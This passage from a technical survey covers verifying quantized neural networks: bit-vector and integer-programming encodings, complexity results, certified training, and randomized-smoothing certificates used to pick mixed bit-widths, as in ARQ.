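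Quantization-aware training helped in some cases. For the convolutional Credit network at 8 bits, it reduced the share of inputs sent on from 24.7% to 4.5%, but for the fully connected Adult network it reduced the share only from 36.0% to 33.9%.

The baselines are the same quantized networks without correction. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen measure computation by counting each multiplication as the square of its number of bits, which gives 64 for 8 bits, 144 for 12, 256 for 16 and 576 for 32-bit floating point (only 24 of its bits take part in the multiplication). Starting from 8 bits, adaptive refinement averaged about 135, which is 4.3 times less than the reference network and 2.1 times as much as an uncorrected 8-bit network. For MNIST, starting from 12 bits took less computation because the 8-bit pass was usually wasted. The amount of computation changed little when they corrupted the MNIST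 images with snow, noise or blur.

These are averages. For an input that fails at every width, the count is 64 + 144 + 256 + 576 = 1,040, almost twice the count for the reference network alone, which matters for a controller with a fixed deadline. The count also leaves out memory. Storing all four networks takes 68 bits per weight instead of 32.

An ensemble of four 8-bit convolutional networks for Credit gave an accepted answer for 99.97% of test inputs, with little more computation than a single network. However, the first network alone covered 94.8%, whereas the same design covered only 75.3% in the main experiment. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen do not explain the difference.

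### The same flight path

For ACAS Xu, they used the original networks to train five smaller classifiers, each with two hidden layers of 25 neurons. They then simulated 10,000 encounters of 300 seconds each, with one decision per second. They adapted the refinement method to start each decision at the width suggested by the previous one.

The corrected system followed the reference network's path exactly in every simulation, with 6.25 times less computation for multiplications. Small errors cannot build up in this feedback loop because the aircraft receives only one of five commands, and it is always the one the reference network would give. Without correction, the 4-bit networks brought the two aircraft within 500 feet of each other in one encounter. The 8-bit networks took a different path in that encounter but kept a safe distance.

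The average differences between the uncorrected paths and the reference path are harder to interpret. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen report 4,669 feet at 16 bits, 18,202 at 12, 72,104 at 8 and 1,295,527 at 4. An aircraft at the system's top speed of 1,200 feet per second covers 360,000 feet in 300 seconds, so two paths from the same starting point can be at most 720,000 feet apart. The 4-bit figure exceeds that limit, so the reported figures are probably sums over many time steps, and the claim that 8-bit paths end up more than 13 miles from the reference path may be wrong.

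### What agreement leaves to prove

As with CEG4N, agreement preserves the reference network's mistakes, even where the 8-bit network alone would have given the right answer.

The original ACAS Xu networks show how serious a preserved error can be. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from collisions to find starting positions that lead to them. They assumed perfect sensors, instant manoeuvres and an intruder flying in a straight line. Within a minute, they found cases where the floating-point networks let the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude. In one, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back. A quantized system that reproduced every decision of the original networks would also reproduce these collisions. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen used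 different, smaller networks, so these collisions may not occur in theirs.

Proving that a corrected system is safe therefore requires a separate proof about the reference network. For an image classifier, this could be a proof of local robustness. For a collision-avoidance system, the proof must cover the aircraft's motion as well as single decisions. Like CEG4N, adaptive refinement then carries over the properties that depend only on the chosen class.

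Robustness over the whole input space also needs a separate proof, because CoMPAQt compares two networks on the same input and does not show how either network's output changes from one input to another. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) treats this global robustness as a relation between several runs of a network.

CoMPAQt's program describes the reference network in exact arithmetic, but the device runs it in floating point, so a strict guarantee would also have to add the possible rounding errors to d_c. These errors are probably tiny compared with the 8-bit bounds, but some of the 16-bit bounds are as small as 0.003. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen leave rounding imprecision and other hardware faults to future work.

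For an engineer who wants to ship only the 8-bit network, it is enough to show that the network's lead stays positive throughout a region to prove it robust there. This requires neither the QEF bound nor the reference network. Showing that the lead stays above d_c would also prove, by the definition of d_c, that the reference network chooses the same class throughout the region.

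## Verifying the quantized network directly

To prove that the 8-bit network alone is robust, a verifier can encode its integer arithmetic and have a solver search for an input that breaks the property. This requires neither an error bound nor the reference network's margin. The hard part is encoding rounding and clamping exactly, because the usual encodings of real-valued ReLU networks include neither.

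### One neuron as a bit-vector formula

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *QVIP*, use an example network whose first neuron has two inputs and no bias. (Three of these researchers also built QEBVerif.) Its weights and activations have 6 bits, four of them fractional. The stored weights are 9 and −20, which represent 0.5625 and −1.25. The neuron computes

(9x₁ − 20x₂)/16

then rounds the result and clamps it to the range from 0 to 63. The clamp at 0 does the work of the ReLU. For the inputs 10 and 2, the result is 50/16 = 3.125, so the neuron outputs 3.

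A bit-vector is a string of bits with a fixed length. SMT solvers for bit-vectors can reason about the operations that a processor performs on such strings. Dividing by 16 means shifting the string four places to the right, so the neuron becomes

s = 9·x₁ − 20·x₂

t = s >> 4

y = 0 if t < 0, 63 if t > 63, and t otherwise

In 8 bits, 50 is 00110010, and the shift leaves 00000011, which is 3. The shift discards the remainder, so it always rounds down. Henzinger and colleagues define their quantized networks this way. For the inputs 14 and 0, rounding down gives 7, but hardware that rounds to the nearest integer gives 8, so a proof for one kind of rounding does not cover the other. Adding 8 to s before the shift would model rounding to the nearest integer.

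The formula for a whole network contains these three lines for every neuron. Giacobbe and colleagues had already verified networks in this form, and Henzinger and colleagues looked for ways to simplify the formula before running the solver. They first used interval arithmetic to find the range of every neuron. Suppose x₁ lies between 6 and 14 and x₂ between 0 and 6. Then s lies between −66 and 126, and t between −5 and 7. The neuron can never reach 63, so the formula does not need that case.

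The ranges also show how long each bit-vector has to be. The older encoding would reserve 14 bits for s, but 8 are enough here. A third simplification saves multiplications. If the formula already contains 3x, 6x can be computed by shifting 3x one place to the left.

Henzinger and colleagues tested the simplifications on 391 MNIST robustness tasks. With all of them on, the solver finished 318 tasks. Without the removal of impossible cases, it finished only 88. It still finished 315 without the shorter bit-vectors and 316 without the saved multiplications. The solver, Boolector, starts with a quick but incomplete search and turns to a slower, complete one if that fails. Henzinger and colleagues suspect that these last two simplifications help the complete search but hinder the quick one.

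### The same neuron as linear constraints

QVIP describes the neuron with integer linear constraints. On a graph, rounding and clamping form a staircase, and QVIP gives each step its own 0–1 variable. With rounding to the nearest integer and the same input ranges, the output lies between 0 and 8, so the neuron needs nine variables, v₀ to v₈:

v₀ + v₁ + … + v₈ = 1

y = 0·v₀ + 1·v₁ + … + 8·v₈

(9x₁ − 20x₂)/16 < 0.5v₀ + 1.5v₁ + … + 7.5v₇ + M·v₈

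(9x₁ − 20x₂)/16 ≥ −M·v₀ + 0.5v₁ + 1.5v₂ + … + 7.5v₈

M is again a constant larger than any value that occurs. Exactly one variable equals 1, and the last two lines ensure that its step contains the sum. For the inputs 10 and 2, the sum is 3.125, which lies between 2.5 and 3.5, so v₃ = 1 and y = 3.

Without the input ranges, this neuron would need 64 variables and a 10-bit one would need 1,024, but the number of constraints would stay at four. Gurobi does not accept strict inequalities, so QVIP replaces "<" with "≤" and adds a small constant to the left side. Because the sum is always a multiple of 1/16, any constant between 0 and 1/16 gives the same result as the strict inequality.

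Mistry, Saha and Biswas (2022), in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, avoid having a variable for each step. They let the solver choose an integer t and allow it only one choice. With z = (9x₁ − 20x₂)/16, the constraint is

z − 15/16 ≤ t ≤ z

Since z is a multiple of 1/16, the only integer in this interval is z rounded down. If z is 3.125, the interval runs from 2.1875 to 3.125, so t must be 3. Clamping then requires extra 0–1 variables, as it does for an ordinary ReLU, but the number of variables no longer depends on the number of steps.

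The two approaches differ in how easily they model overflow. Bit-vectors wrap around, as numbers do on many processors. Mistry and colleagues consider wrap-around difficult to express in a linear program, so they assume that the hardware clamps out-of-range values instead. Their general formula correctly clamps 8-bit values to between −128 and 127, but their worked examples use −256 to 255, the range of a signed 9-bit number, so a tool that followed the examples would verify a different network.

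Both linear encodings are exact in theory, but Gurobi can accept small constraint violations, whereas a bit-vector solver works directly on the bits.

### How far the solvers have come

Henzinger and colleagues simplified Giacobbe and colleagues' encoding. When they ran the original encoding on their own 6-bit MNIST network with a newer solver, the median search took 47 minutes, compared with 5 seconds for the simplified version. Each median includes only the tasks that version finished, and the simplified version finished many more of the hard ones.

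In 2022, QVIP was faster still. The table shows the share of tasks that the bit-vector method and QVIP each finished within two hours. All the networks are quantized to 6 bits, and both tools used one processor thread. The radius is the maximum number of brightness steps by which each pixel may change.

| Network | Method | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, from Henzinger and colleagues | Bit-vectors | 100% | 93.9% | 72.9% | 54.6% |
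| | QVIP | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MNIST, 100 hidden neurons | Bit-vectors | 83.7% | 22% | 4.2% | 0% |
| | QVIP | 100% | 97% | 94.8% | 80.8% |
| MNIST, 64 + 32 hidden neurons | Bit-vectors | 42% | 6.1% | 0% | 0% |
| | QVIP | 98% | 85.7% | 43.8% | 20.4% |

At radius 2 on the first network, the bit-vector method took 3,388 seconds in total for the tasks it finished, and QVIP took 1.55 seconds for the same tasks.

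The size of the first network is unclear. Henzinger and colleagues describe two hidden layers, with 64 and 32 neurons, but Zhang and colleagues list only the layer of 64. The bit-vector method did far better on this network than on the one in the last rows, which certainly has both layers. The lack of a second layer could explain the difference, but so could different training. The 2020 results may therefore apply to a smaller network than the one described.

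Henzinger and colleagues had expected linear programming to be extremely inefficient for quantized networks because their activation functions have so many steps. It wasn't, probably in part because of interval arithmetic, which removed 55 of the 64 steps in the example neuron before the search began.

Zhang and colleagues also trained networks with 4, 8 and 10 bits and tested larger radii. These are the shares that QVIP finished for the network with two hidden layers, now with 28 threads:

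| Bits | r = 2 | r = 4 | r = 6 | r = 10 | r = 20 | r = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 44.9% | 26% | 32.7% | 75% | 89.1% |
| 6 | 95.9% | 24.5% | 4% | 10.2% | 29.8% | 74.5% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Giacobbe and colleagues found that each extra bit roughly doubled the search time, but here the 8-bit and 10-bit networks are much easier to verify than the 6-bit one. The difficulty seems to depend mostly on how close the radius is to the largest one at which the network is still robust. A proof is easy well below that limit, and the solver soon finds a counterexample well above it. The 8-bit and 10-bit networks were much more robust than the others, so their hard cases only appear at larger radii. All four networks are about 97% accurate, so a test on unmodified images would not have revealed the difference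 in robustness.

Zhang and colleagues compared four separately trained networks, simulating the rounding during training so that each network could adapt to its own bit-width. Giacobbe and colleagues quantized a single network after training, which may be why they saw robustness on individual images appear and disappear as the bit-width changed.

The networks are still tiny. Zhang and colleagues count 894 neurons in their largest network, but 784 of these are input pixels. Mistry and colleagues tested MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, among others, and report that their method was about ten times faster than bit-vector encodings in most cases. On a collision-avoidance benchmark, generating the constraints took about 17 minutes, while solving them took a fraction of a second in most cases.

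### NP-complete or PSPACE-hard

Henzinger and colleagues also proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard, a result often cited as evidence that quantization makes verification fundamentally harder. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most researchers believe that its hardest problems are harder than any in NP, where a proposed solution can be checked quickly.

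For an ordinary quantized network, a counterexample is quick to check because it is a short list of integers, and running the network on them shows whether the property fails. The PSPACE result relies on the property being a formula about individual bits and on the problem statement giving the bit-width as a separate number written in binary, both of which are unusual. Writing the number one million takes only 20 binary digits, but every number in a network with that bit-width is a million bits long. A counterexample can therefore be exponentially longer than the problem statement.

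Henzinger and colleagues use these long numbers to encode logical puzzles of the form "for every a there is a b such that...". Suppose exactly one of a and b has to be true. The two-bit string 01 lists both possible values of a, and the solver looks for a string b that gives the right answer in each position, which here is 10. The network supplies the strings, and the property compares them bit by bit, so it checks every case at once. Each additional "for every" doubles the length of the strings, so 30 of them require about a billion bits.

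Alsmann and colleagues (2026) worked out what happens when either condition is missing:

| Setting | Linear properties | Bit-vector properties |
|---|---|---|
| Network already quantized | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Bit-width given separately, fixed-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Bit-width given separately, floating-point with a fixed exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
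| Bit-width given separately, any floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard |

They call the lower three settings dynamically quantized because the network is given with exact weights and the format is a separate input. Their result for linear properties in these settings assumes that quantization takes polynomial time. For general floating-point formats with bit-vector properties, the exact complexity is unknown, but the problem is in NEXPTIME, the class in which even checking a solution may take exponential time.

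A table by Alsmann and colleagues shows that the extra difficulty arises only when the properties are richer and the bit-width is given separately. They nevertheless attribute it to the richer properties, while Henzinger and colleagues attribute it to the quantized networks, because bit-vector formulas by themselves are only NP-complete.

Neither condition applies to a robustness check on a finished 4-bit or 8-bit network, so the PSPACE result cannot explain why tools for quantized networks have lagged behind.

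### Training a network for easy proofs

Changing the network can also make proofs easier. Lechner and colleagues train it with quantization-aware interval bound propagation (QA-IBP), so that interval arithmetic alone is usually enough to prove robustness.

For each input image, the training program passes a whole box of nearby images through the integer network. It represents the range of each number by its centre μ and half-width r. A weighted sum then has

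centre Σ wᵢ·μᵢ + b and half-width Σ |wᵢ|·rᵢ

In the example neuron, the inputs are 10 ± 4 and 3 ± 3. The centre is 90 − 60 = 30 and the half-width is 36 + 60 = 96, so the range is again −66 to 126. The program then scales, rounds and clamps both ends. This is sound because none of these steps can reverse the order of two numbers.

Let low(c) be the lower bound on the correct class's score, and high(i) the upper bound on the score of another class i. Training minimizes

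L = Σ max(0, high(i) − low(c))

where the sum runs over all the incorrect classes. If low(c) is 40 and two other classes have upper bounds of 35 and 52, only the second one contributes, and L is 12. Once every other upper bound is below low(c), the loss is zero and the robustness proof succeeds.

Training adjusts each weight according to the slope of the loss, but most small adjustments leave a rounded value unchanged. Lechner and colleagues therefore use the straight-through estimator, a common workaround that rounds when computing the loss but treats rounding as a line of slope 1 when computing the adjustments. They also increase the radius gradually from 0 to 4 during training.

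After training, a complete verifier handles the images for which the bounds are inconclusive. It keeps a list of boxes, starting with the full input region. For each box, it recomputes the bounds and discards the box if they prove robustness. Otherwise it runs an attack inside the box, and if the attack also fails, it splits the box in half along its widest input dimension. The splitting must end because the inputs are integers and a box containing a single input has exact bounds, whereas a real-valued network's boxes could be divided forever. The worst case is still infeasible in practice, since changing each of 784 pixels by at most one step already allows about 10³⁷⁴ images. The verifier does run entirely on a graphics processor, unlike the SMT and MILP solvers.

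The experiments used 8-bit image networks with seven layers for MNIST and five for Fashion-MNIST. The verifier had 20 seconds per image. The table shows the share of images each network classifies correctly, followed by the shares that Lechner and colleagues list as certified at radii 1 and 4.

| Method | MNIST: correct | r = 1 | r = 4 | Fashion: correct | r = 1 | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
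| Bit-vectors, Giacobbe and colleagues | 97.1% | 92% | 0% | 85.6% | 44% | 0% |
| Bit-vectors, Henzinger and colleagues | 97.1% | 99% | 53% | 85.6% | 76% | 36% |
| QA-IBP | 99.2% | 98.8% | 95.6% | 86.3% | 80.0% | 59.8% |

The first two rows aren't directly comparable with the others because they come from Henzinger and colleagues' smaller 6-bit networks and use a few hundred test images at most. The small sample is how 99% can be certified when only 97.1% are correct. The certified shares in those rows also almost exactly match the share of tasks that the solvers finished, so the 0% at radius 4 shows that the solver ran out of time, not that the network was vulnerable to attack.

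Most of the improvement comes from training. When Lechner and colleagues left out the box-splitting and kept only the bounds and the attack, the share of undecided images at radius 4 rose from 3.47% to just 3.51% for MNIST and from 18.51% to 19.23% for Fashion-MNIST.

The method failed on CIFAR-10. With one training setting, the network reached 83.1% accuracy but no images were certified. With another, 22.4% of images were certified at radius 4 but only 30.0% were classified correctly. Even on MNIST, larger networks were accurate but had no certified images. Lechner and colleagues traced this to clamping. The computed ranges are wider than the values that occur, so their ends reach the limits of the integer format, where the slope is zero and training receives no signal. They suggest number formats that adapt to the ranges during training, and say mixed bit-widths might also help.

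### A new bit-width needs a new proof

A direct proof can cover a network with mixed bit-widths if the encoding allows them. QVIP's definition lets each layer have its own formats, although Zhang and colleagues tested only uniform networks with 8-bit inputs. The tool QNNVerifier requires one precision throughout the network.

Mistry and colleagues allow a different format for every neuron, but if the numbers entering a layer have different formats, the layer first cuts them all down to the smallest number of fractional bits among them. In one of their examples, the inputs have 5, 4, 3 and 2 fractional bits. This step changes the first input from 3.469 to 3.25, so its extra bits are mostly wasted. The layer's weights get the same number of fractional bits, so an engineer cannot choose the precision of weights and activations independently.

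Even with a flexible encoding, each proof covers only one assignment of bit-widths. Suppose the weights of the example neuron go from 6 bits to 4, with two fractional bits instead of four. They become 2 and −5, and the neuron computes (2x₁ − 5x₂)/4. For the inputs 14 and 0, it outputs 7 instead of 8. Later neurons receive different numbers, so the earlier proof of safety no longer applies. Changing a layer from 8 bits to 4 has the same effect on all its neurons.

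The time needed to verify a network from scratch varies greatly. At radius 2, QVIP took about 13 seconds in total for 48 images on the 8-bit network with two hidden layers, but almost four hours for 50 images on the 4-bit version. A synthesis tool that called QVIP for every candidate would take times like these for each one.

Parts of an interval proof can remain valid after the change. The ranges of the layers before the changed one stay the same. In the example, the changed neuron's range shrinks from 0–8 to 0–7, so any later step that relied only on the range 0–8 is still valid. If every neuron in the changed layer stays within its old range, an interval proof for the remaining layers carries over without recalculation. Quadapter's safe sets apply a similar idea but allow each layer to change more. An exact search does not carry over in this way because it depends on how the neurons' values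 are related as well as on their ranges.

Zhang and colleagues considered another kind of reuse, which verifies the original network first and then uses differential verification to transfer the result to the quantized one. They rejected it for two reasons. The differential methods available in 2022 were incomplete, so they could raise false alarms about a robust network. Quantization can also make a non-robust network robust, which leaves no original proof to transfer. QEBVerif later provided a complete method for error bounds, but it doesn't solve the second problem and still needs a large enough margin.

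Counterexamples are much easier to reuse than proofs, because testing an old counterexample on a new bit-width assignment takes a single run of the network instead of a new search. CEG4N reuses counterexamples in this way by keeping a list of inputs.

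## ARQ: mixed-precision search guided by statistical robustness certificates

Randomized smoothing certifies robustness using only a network's outputs, so unlike an exact proof, it does not need to model the network's rounding. However, each certificate has a small, known probability of being false. *ARQ* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses these certificates to choose bit-widths for image networks far larger than exact methods can handle.

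### A vote among noisy copies

A smoothed classifier is built from a network called the base classifier. It adds random noise to every pixel value of an image and runs the base classifier on the result. It repeats this many times and returns the most frequent class. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and independent for each pixel value.

Suppose the base classifier chooses class A for at least a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is above one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the smoothed classifier then chooses A for every input within a Euclidean distance of

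R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

Changing the image shifts all its noisy copies, and some may cross into the region of another class. Among base classifiers with the same p, A loses the most votes when the boundary between the classes is flat and perpendicular to the shift. After a shift of length d, A's share is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which falls to one half when d = R.

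Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to pick the likely winner and 100,000 new ones to calculate a lower limit for p that is correct with a probability of at least 99.9%. If the lower limit is not above one half, the procedure abstains. If σ is 0.5 and the network chooses A for 90,000 of the new copies, the lower limit is about 0.897 and Φ⁻¹(0.897) is about 1.265, so R is about 0.63. With this R, an attacker could change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image (32 × 32 pixels in three colours) by almost three of the 255 brightness steps without changing the winner.

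The calculation uses only the classes that the network returned. The theorem assumes nothing about how the network computed them, so it holds for any mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit layers, with rounding, clamping or even overflow, and none of these needs an encoding. Certifying an image requires running the network about 100,000 times, which took 110 seconds for ResNet-50, a network with about 25 million parameters. Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier classified 67% of images correctly, and 49% of images correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5.

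### Noise on integer hardware

The theorem assumes that the noise is exactly Gaussian and that adding it causes no rounding. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, show that a certificate can be wrong when these assumptions fail. Floating-point addition rounds the sum of the input and the noise, and the rounded sum can retain a trace of the input. For example, some sums can arise from 0 but not from 210/255. They wrote a one-line classifier that looks for this trace. Smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, although the smoothed classifier chooses the other class at 0, only 0.82 away. They designed this classifier to fail, and found no substantial difference for ordinary image networks.

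More fundamentally, integer hardware cannot generate or add Gaussian noise. In *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks*, Lin, Lou and colleagues (2021) considered rounding the noise in advance but thought the resulting error would be too difficult to account for. They instead used a discrete Gaussian distribution, which produces only whole numbers of steps. The probability of a change of k steps is proportional to e^(−k²/2σ²), with σ measured in steps. The device looks up Φ⁻¹ in a table for this distribution and returns the squared radius to avoid taking a square root.

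Lin and colleagues trained 8-bit networks with this noise and with simulated rounding, using ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for Caltech-101, which contains photographs of 101 kinds of object. Certified accuracy was close to that of the floating-point networks and slightly lower in a few cases. They define certified accuracy as a share of the images on which the procedure does not abstain, so their figures are not directly comparable with those of Cohen and colleagues. On a desktop processor, quantization cut the time per image from 194.4 to 55.8 seconds for CIFAR-10 and from 159.9 to 29.5 seconds for Caltech-101. On an iPhone 11, the floating-point version took more than eight minutes for a single CIFAR-10 image.

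The speed-up is clearer than the guarantee. Voráček and Hein could not verify the proof, and they note that the method can certify only whole-number radii. The step they question uses the table for a single pixel value to calculate probabilities for shifts in every direction. This works for continuous Gaussian noise, which is the same in all directions, but noise on a grid is not. Measured along the diagonal between two pixel values, for example, grid noise falls on multiples of about 0.71 steps. This leaves a gap in the proof, though the numerical effect is probably tiny because σ = 0.25 spans about 64 brightness steps.

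Voráček and Hein solve this by rounding the noisy image to whole brightness steps and treating the rounding as the first operation of the base classifier. The theorem allows any base classifier, so the original formula still holds. Their program draws the rounded noise directly by comparing random 64-bit integers with precomputed thresholds. It certified almost the same accuracy as the standard method and took 9.87 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 9.82. They tested it with floating-point networks, but the sampling should suit integer hardware too.

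### How ARQ chooses the bit-widths

ARQ searches for bit-widths using reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent makes a series of choices, receives a numerical reward and learns which choices lead to higher rewards. The agent goes through the network layer by layer. For each layer, it receives a description (including the layer's type and size and the previous choice) and picks two numbers between 0 and 1, one for the weights and one for the activations. ARQ converts these into bit-widths. If the allowed widths were 2 to 8 bits, for example, 0.5 would become 5 bits. The first and last layers always get 8 bits.

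The user sets a budget in bit operations, which count each multiplication as the product of the two bit-widths. If the agent's assignment is over budget, ARQ reduces the widths one layer at a time, starting from the back. It then quantizes the network, trains it briefly on noisy images and certifies the smoothed classifier on 500 images with 500 noisy copies each. The reward is

average certified radius of the quantized network − average certified radius of the original

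Every choice in the round receives the same reward, because the radius depends on all the layers together. At the end, ARQ returns the assignment with the highest reward.

Accuracy on noisy images, which Yang and colleagues could have rewarded instead, is a poor guide to the radius. With σ = 0.5, raising p from 0.60 to 0.65 adds 0.07 to an image's radius, while raising it from 0.94 to 0.99 adds 0.39. Raising it from 0.40 to 0.45 adds nothing, because the smoothed classifier still cannot certify the image.

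### Reusing the original network's certificate

Certifying 500 images in every round is expensive. ARQ reduces the cost with a method from Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, which brings back the error bound and the margin in statistical form. Let p_A be the original network's vote share for the winner and p_B its share for the runner-up. If the original and quantized networks disagree on at most a share ζ of the noisy copies, quantization can lower p_A by at most ζ and raise p_B by at most ζ. The winner therefore stays the same if

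p_A − ζ > p_B + ζ

This is the margin condition with votes in place of scores, so the vote lead must exceed 2ζ. The quantized network's certified radius is at least σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A − ζ). Ugare and colleagues measured an average ζ of 0.009 for an 8-bit version of a 110-layer CIFAR-10 network. In the example with 90,000 votes, this ζ would reduce the radius from 0.63 to 0.61.

Estimating ζ takes fewer samples than estimating p from scratch because shares close to 0 vary less from sample to sample. Estimating a share of 5% to within half a percentage point takes about 41,500 noisy copies, compared with 216,900 for a share of 50%. The method also reuses the original network's answers, so only the quantized network has to run again. Both estimates can be wrong, so their failure probabilities add up.

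Ugare and colleagues report speed-ups of up to 4.1 times, but the speed-up within ARQ was 1.32 times. The 3-bit and 4-bit networks in ARQ's search probably differ from the original in their predictions more often than 8-bit networks do, which would make ζ larger and less useful.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Yang and colleagues compared ARQ with PACT, which uses the same bit-width throughout, and with four methods that choose mixed widths without using certified radii. One of them, HAQ, uses the same kind of agent as ARQ but rewards it for accuracy. All the methods received noisy images during the search. The final evaluation used 500 images, with a million noisy copies of each.

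For ImageNet, the budget was the computation needed when using 4 bits everywhere. Each multiplication then takes 4 × 4 = 16 bit operations, about 1.5% of the 32 × 32 = 1,024 needed at 32 bits. The table shows average certified radii for ResNet-50 and for MobileNetV2, a much smaller network designed for mobile devices.

| Network | σ | Floating point | ARQ | Best other mixed method | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
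| ResNet-50 | 0.25 | 0.488 | 0.472 | 0.464 | 0.460 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.5 | 0.743 | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.715 |
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 0.914 | 0.916 | 0.891 | 0.884 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.25 | 0.457 | 0.385 | 0.358 | 0.376 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.5 | 0.668 | 0.576 | 0.573 | 0.564 |
| MobileNetV2 | 1 | 0.846 | 0.774 | 0.712 | 0.757 |

ARQ has the largest average radius of the quantized networks in every row. Its ResNet-50 networks come close to the original network's radius, but its MobileNetV2 networks lose between 9% and 16% of it. Most of the 64-fold saving in bit operations comes from the budget, since every method in the table had to meet it. ARQ's own contribution is the radius it gains over the methods in the last two columns.

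With σ = 1, ARQ's MobileNetV2 network is nearly as robust as a uniform 5-bit version, which has an average radius of 0.776. Yang and colleagues estimate that ARQ's network would take 17.1 milliseconds per batch of 16 images on a chip that supports mixed widths, compared with 21.6 for the 5-bit version and 16.6 for the 4-bit one. On CIFAR-10, ViT-tiny, a small transformer, had an average radius of 0.388 with ARQ, 0.369 with PACT and 0.406 in floating point.

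On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, σ = 0.5 and a 3-bit budget, ARQ reached 0.530, compared with 0.518 for HAQ and 0.539 in floating point. When Yang and colleagues replaced ARQ's reward with accuracy on noisy images, its result fell to 0.518, the same as HAQ's, so the reward seems to explain the whole gain. But the gain is modest, and changing the agent's learning rate alone moved ARQ's result between 0.521 and 0.530.

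With 4-bit and 5-bit budgets, ARQ's networks had larger average radii than the floating-point original. Training after quantization may partly explain this. When Yang and colleagues extended this training from 10 to 90 passes through the data, even the 3-bit network's average radius rose to 0.545, above the original's 0.539.

The search took 2.8 hours for ResNet-20 and 72 hours for ResNet-50, compared with 43 hours for HAQ on ResNet-50. The best bit-width assignment depends on σ. For ResNet-50, the agent quantized the early layers more heavily at σ = 0.25 than at the higher noise levels, so a designer who changes σ should probably repeat the search.

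### Is the average radius a good target?

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) prove in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a useless classifier can have an arbitrarily large average radius. For example, a classifier that always chose the same class would be right on a tenth of CIFAR-10. With a million noisy copies per image, each correctly classified image would get a radius of about 4.35σ. If the misclassified images count as zero, the average at σ = 1 is 0.43, not far below the ResNet-20's 0.55. Doubling σ would double the constant classifier's average.

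Sun and colleagues also found that training methods which increase the average radius consistently make networks less robust on difficult images. ARQ could in principle do the same, since its reward favours images that already have a large radius. The results at separate radii suggest that it mostly did not. These are the shares of CIFAR-10 images, at σ = 0.5 and a 3-bit budget, that each network classified correctly with at least the given radius:

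| Method | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARQ | 67.2% | 54.6% | 43.2% | 32.6% | 22.2% | 14.2% |
| HAQ | 66.4% | 53.4% | 43.0% | 32.8% | 21.6% | 13.0% |

ARQ is ahead at both small and large radii, except at 0.75, but the differences are small. Its lead of 0.8 percentage points at radius 0 amounts to four of the 500 images.

### From noise to a minimum bit-width

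*QuantiBias* (2026) applies the same bell-curve calculation to language models, but treats the rounding errors in the weights as the noise. Let m be the margin by which a model prefers one response to another, and suppose that rounding to b bits changes this margin by a random amount with standard deviation √κ·2^(−b), where κ measures how sensitive the margin is to the weights. The preference then flips with a probability of at most α if

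b ≥ ½·log₂(κz²/m²)

where z = Φ⁻¹(1 − α), or about 2.33 for a probability of 1%. Halving the margin therefore requires one more bit. The study concludes that no single bit-width is safe for all behaviours, because refusing a request, for example, tends to have a wider margin than avoiding bias in open-ended answers.

This formula gives a designer a bit-width without a search, but *QuantiBias* describes it as an average-case result, not a worst-case certificate. A finished model has one fixed set of rounding errors, which may be worse than average for a particular behaviour.

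### One image and many runs

A smoothing certificate applies to the vote over noisy copies of an image, so a single run of ARQ's 4-bit network on the clean image has no guarantee. With 100 noisy copies per image, a 4-bit network needs about 1.6 times as many bit operations as a single floating-point run, which more than cancels the saving from quantization. Using fewer copies also makes the classifier abstain more often. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000.

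Two methods aim to reduce the computation needed for certification. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to predict the vote and calibrates its predictions so that the certified radii are correct with high probability. Such calibration normally assumes that later inputs resemble the calibration inputs. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) propagates the noise through a linear approximation of the network and reports a nearly tenfold speed-up. This approach may not transfer easily to quantized networks, because their outputs change in steps.

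Euclidean distance is an even worse fit for per-pixel robustness properties on ImageNet than on MNIST. An ImageNet image at the usual 224 × 224 resolution has 150,528 values, so changing each by one step (1/255) moves the image a distance of 1.52. Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1 and 19% at a radius of 2. Other kinds of noise give guarantees for other distances, and *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) extends the method to inputs that combine images and text.

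Each certificate covers only inputs close to one image. ARQ's average over 500 images therefore doesn't guarantee robustness for any other image, which would need its own certificate. Each certificate also has a failure probability of 0.1%, so up to ten in 10,000 could be expected to be false.

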